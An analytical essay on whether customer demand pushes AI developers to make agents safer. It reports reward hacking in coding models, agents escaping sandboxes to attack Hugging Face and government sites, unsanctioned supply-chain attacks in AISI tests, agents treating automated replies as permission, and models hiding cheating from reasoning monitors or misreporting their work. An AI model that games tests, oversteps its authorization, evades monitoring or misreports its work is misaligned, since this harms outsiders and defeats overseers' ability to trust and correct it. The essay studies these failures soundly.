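Suppose a bank tells an agent to collect financial statements from its suppliers' websites overnight. One site asks for a password, and the agent finds a leaked one that works. The bank gets its statements, but the supplier might sue. The bank would pay to avoid a lawsuit, so it has a reason to care about harm to an outsider. It had no such reason when a fraudster used the same model to harm somebody else. Agents could therefore strengthen the race-to-the-top argument by giving customers a stake in risks that used to fall only on other people.

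### Passing the tests without doing the work

Programmers encountered a milder version of this problem in 2025, when coding models sometimes wrote programs that passed their tests but did not work. Asked for a function to calculate the interest on any loan, a model might write one that gave the right answers only for the three loans in the test file. Users complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, took shortcuts like this.

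OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. Developers train coding models partly by having them attempt a task many times, scoring the results with an automatic grader, and making the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The grader can run the tests but may not be able to check whether the program does what the user wanted, so the model learns to cheat if cheating passes the tests.

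As a simple model, suppose an attempt earns 1 if it passes, 0 if it fails and −1 if the grader catches the model cheating. Honest work passes with probability $p$. Cheating always passes unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability $q$. Cheating then earns more on average when

$$(1-q) - q > p \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \frac{1-p}{2}$$

On a task the model can do honestly 90% of the time, the grader only has to catch a little over 5% of cheating for honesty to earn more reward than cheating. On an impossible task, it has to catch more than half. Training will therefore teach cheating mainly on the hardest tasks, which are often the hardest for customers to check.

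The developer could also reward the model for stopping and admitting it can't do the task. If stopping earns 0.4, the grader needs to catch only 30% of cheating on impossible tasks. But the model will also give up on tasks it had a 30% chance of completing, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Customers would call that model lazy. The developer can avoid this only if its grader can tell an impossible task from a hard one.

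Developers did make progress. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them. After customers complained, Anthropic worked on the fault and advertised the improvement, as the race-to-the-top argument predicts.

Other results from that year were less reassuring. OpenAI's researchers found that a second model could catch cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when they penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in unrelated tests. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model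 still cheated. A developer can therefore fix the behaviour that worries safety researchers without fixing the behaviour that annoys customers, or the reverse.

### The incidents of 2026

Reward hacking was also a main cause of the year's best-known agent failure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

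OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. This fits the simple model, in which agents have the strongest reason to cheat on tasks that can't be done honestly. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and grading code during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced the habit. It says this may have contributed to the attack.

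Most of the cheating agents already had the answer they needed, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they found it. A customer whose agent behaved like this would have paid for days of computing that achieved nothing.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

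The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) had an incident too, when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone don't show which model is more prone to such actions, because the two may have had different numbers of runs. But Anthropic's model evidently exceeded its bounds despite the company's reputation for safety. Willison found the behaviour unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off classifiers that might have stopped them.

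All these tests asked a model to attack something, which few customers do. Some incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September are closer to office work. Its agents had been gathering information from US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that some agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though the data was public. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes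 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Safeguards that only customers had

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the July attack. It later found that, in the same hacking test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's attempts to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests.

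OpenAI left safeguards off to learn what the models could do without them. But the pattern fits the critics' argument well. The company had built strong protection for the products it sold and hadn't extended it to internal tests, where a failure would mostly hurt other people. The attack didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or interrupt its products, so customers had no direct reason to complain.

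A defender of the race to the top could find some support in the same facts. OpenAI had already developed these safeguards for customers and for other internal work, so it could extend them within weeks instead of having to invent them. Work on product safety made it easier to adopt a measure that reduces public risk, even though it took an attack to get the company to do so. However, the hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own, and the company has an interest in reassuring customers about the version they use.

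### Are more capable models easier to direct?

In Anthropic's early experiments, the same prompt helped large models more than small ones. This supports the expectation that steerability improves with capability, since a model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it, but the newest agents complicate that expectation.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models before Astra's release. AISI gave each model a cybersecurity task and used language models to simulate the entire environment, so the test could do no real harm. It counted how often each model went outside the task and completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

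| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The rate rises from the oldest model to the newest, but a completed attack requires skill as well as a willingness to try:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{tried}) \times P(\text{succeeded} \mid \text{tried})$$

The results don't prove that Astra was almost five times as willing as Sol to break the rules. The last two figures in the table would be the same if both models had tried in 35% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%. Astra is certainly better at hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest test, a simulated company network, in every run it finished, while Sol failed every time.

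Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. The cause may not matter much to whoever has to direct the model, because a model that is equally willing to overstep but better at it will do more damage unless its developer also makes it more obedient.

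Astra was easier to direct in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking. Help Net Security says the two older models never did. AISI's setup answered with an automatic message telling Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking permission helps only if the agent won't go ahead without a clear yes, and a business that leaves an agent running overnight may well set up a similar automatic reply.

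Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem either. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets when AISI told it that only the listed parts of its local environment were in scope. The 29.2% rate doesn't predict how often buyers' own agents would complete such attacks, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour and had given the model a hacking task. Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

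More capable agents can exceed their instructions because they are more persistent. OpenAI described an internal model that could work towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but this one often looked for a way round them. Customers want an agent that keeps going when a job gets difficult, but not one that gets round their instructions to do so. A more capable model can therefore be easier to direct towards a result but harder to keep to acceptable methods.

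### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's agent failures stopped some of its work several times between July and November.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
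| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

Neither pause stopped the company altogether. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued during the first. But OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored, and said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays". The best of Anthropic's classifiers for customers' chats probably adds less than 1%. The two systems do different jobs, since OpenAI's has to follow an agent's actions and reasoning over a whole task, but the comparison suggests that supervising agents may take a lot of computing even if filtering chats takes little.

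The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI closed these routes and resumed training with internet access blocked.

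That work also helped people who had never heard of the incident. The agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers released updated versions. OpenAI probably couldn't have charged anyone for that benefit. OpenAI's repairs to its own systems may be incomplete, since METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

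Anthropic paused some of its training environments too, besides moving engineers to safety work and putting off the training of its next leading model.

#### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancelled release is the best test of the race-to-the-top argument, because customers were about to receive the finished product. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes a model that wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "model laziness". But it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on without checking with them, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

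*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model hadn't met OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorization or reporting its work. OpenAI wanted a model that respected its limits but kept working when a task got hard. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Both faults matter to a paying customer. If an agent wrongly reports that it has tested a program, for example, a manager may ship it untested.

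OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due, depending on the planned day in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the new model follows users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets, and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

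OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 is less favorable. According to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had planned to release. But on this evidence, the delay didn't produce a model clearly more honest than the one customers already had.

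### Capability or tax?

On one reading of the cancelled release, OpenAI had a defective product. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is worse at its job, so fixing it is ordinary product development, much as LeCun says of fixing jet engines that explode. On this reading, GPT-6.1 wasn't ready in October, and its scores on other tasks had made it look more finished than it was. Any rival that wants to sell agents for long unattended jobs will have to solve the same problem.

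The other reading is that OpenAI had a more capable model and accepted weeks of delay rather than release it. Many customers might have bought it, as they bought earlier coding models that cheated. Jain's remark about a trade-off supports this reading, and so does Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

The first reading fits the shelved model better than the training pauses. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of faults that would have affected its users. It paused training largely because agents that no customer was using had attacked outsiders or escaped their restrictions. Better-aligned training may lead to better products later, but blocking internet access and repairing sandboxes mainly protect the public. The race-to-the-top argument doesn't explain why customers would pay for those measures. OpenAI also had lawmakers and government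 agencies to worry about.

Sales could help decide between the two readings, but the totals so far are inconclusive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when OpenAI's troubles began, so there is no obvious sign that customers left OpenAI for its main rival. But Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own, and some customers disliked its recent models. Investors' confidence in OpenAI doesn't show what customers did either. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, though it had put off its stock-market listing until the following year.

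More detailed records would be better. OpenAI and the cloud companies that sell its models could compare customers who give agents long unattended jobs with customers who mostly ask short questions. If the first group moved work to rivals just after the July and September disclosures, OpenAI lost business because of unsafe behaviour. If they left in October, when a rival had a newer model, and came back for GPT-6.2, OpenAI lost business because of the delay. Customers who stayed throughout may have found switching too much trouble or decided that every developer had the same problem.

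OpenAI could also give GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 the same jobs and publish how often each finished the work, exceeded its instructions and reported honestly. If GPT-6.2 finished as many jobs with fewer violations, the delay made the product better. If it stayed within its instructions only by giving up more often, customers would have to decide whether fewer violations made up for more unfinished jobs.

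Suppose a finished job is worth $50 to a customer. A persistent agent finishes 90% of its jobs and oversteps in 2% of them, while a careful one finishes 85% and oversteps in 0.1%. If each violation costs the customer $X$, the careful agent is worth more when

$$0.85 \times 50 - 0.001X > 0.90 \times 50 - 0.02X$$

which means when $X$ is more than about $132. A bank whose agent deletes its records would lose far more than that, so it would regard the careful agent as the more capable one. If the agent breaks into a stranger's website and nobody traces it to the bank, $X$ is zero for the bank, and the persistent agent is the better buy.
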